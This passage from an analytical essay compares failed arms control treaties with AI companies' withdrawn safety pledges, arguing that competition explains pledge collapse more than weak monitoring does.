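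The last way is to withdraw openly. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise from its published principles in February 2025. Two senior executives explained the new principles partly by citing global competition for AI leadership, which they wanted democracies to win. A year later, Anthropic similarly removed its commitment to pause, although it had already weakened its policy in stages. States have withdrawn from far more formal commitments. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists several abandoned agreements, including the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty (which allowed observation flights over members' territory) and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in New START's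 inspections and data exchanges.

Verification cannot prevent a party from withdrawing openly, but requiring notice gives the others time to respond. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty, whereas Google could change its principles at any time.

A single pledge can also fail in several of these ways. The INF Treaty went through years of disputed accusations, counter-charges about the definition of a cruise missile, public identification of the Russian weapon and finally American withdrawal. Hidden tests contributed to the first three stages, but the United States chose when to withdraw.

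### Whether competition is the real cause

That choice suggests a different explanation for most of these failures. Perhaps pledges end because the parties are competing and no longer want restraint, and hidden tests are only an early symptom. This is consistent with the inequality. If competition reduces the value of continued restraint from 1 to 0.3 per period, the pledge's entire future is worth only 2.7, and a party gains from a violation worth 3 even if exposure is certain. Competition may also make violations more valuable. If it is strong enough, no amount of monitoring can save the pledge, and a party with nothing to gain from secrecy may prefer to leave openly.

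Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also argues that two sides must be willing to strike a deal before the details of enforcement matter. Several cases are consistent with this. China's missiles gave the United States a reason to leave the INF Treaty apart from Russian cheating. Google cited competition, and Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. The interwar naval treaties are an especially clear example because everyone could see the warships, yet the limits still collapsed in the 1930s after German and Japanese politics changed.

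But competition does not explain everything. The Los Alamos experiments began because of doubts about the safety of American weapons rather than a Soviet advance, and Moscow apparently did not know about them when the moratorium ended. The experiments were neither a symptom nor a cause of the moratorium's collapse. Rivals have also agreed to limits while competing intensely. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are better.

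The best evidence that monitoring itself matters comes from two attempts to limit long-range nuclear weapons. An American proposal for a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks, known as SALT I, led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. The superpowers were still rivals in 1972, but relations had improved and the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, so satellites may not fully explain the difference.

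Competition explains when pledges end better than monitoring does, though monitoring better explains which pledges rivals can make. Hidden tests matter most when a party is undecided about staying, because they give its opponents of restraint an argument. They also let a government that already wanted to leave blame someone else. The order may differ for AI companies, which made their promises before anyone had built the means to check them. If competition is the main threat to those promises, embedded evaluators will mostly report on restraint that the companies were already willing to keep, unless a law or an agreement among rivals reduces the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.
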